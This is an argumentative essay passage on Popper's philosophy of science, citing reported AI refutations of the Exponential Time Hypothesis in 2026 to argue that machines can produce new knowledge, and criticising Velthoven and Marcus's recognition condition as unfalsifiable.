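Mathematical results from late 2026 refute the claim that machines cannot produce new knowledge. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a proof verified by the Lean proof checker. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the simpler proofs that researchers posted within days. Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of its faster algorithm with no human input. In Popper's terms, a machine refuted a universal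 statement by finding a counterexample. Nobody knew of such an algorithm before, so the models could not have copied it from their training data.

Velthoven and Marcus allow that an AI might produce "a literal explanation of some kind", but add that a human user would have to recognise it as one. This condition makes their claim unfalsifiable, which is a fault by Popper's own standards. It also fits formal proofs badly, because a program can check them.

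These results are consistent with Popper's account of how knowledge grows. A proof checker that rejects every invalid step provides severe criticism, and a system that submits proofs to it is making conjectures. The results refute only the further claim that conjectures must come from people. People may still be necessary for conjecturing theories about the physical world, since a refutation in complexity theory does not show that a machine could have invented general relativity.
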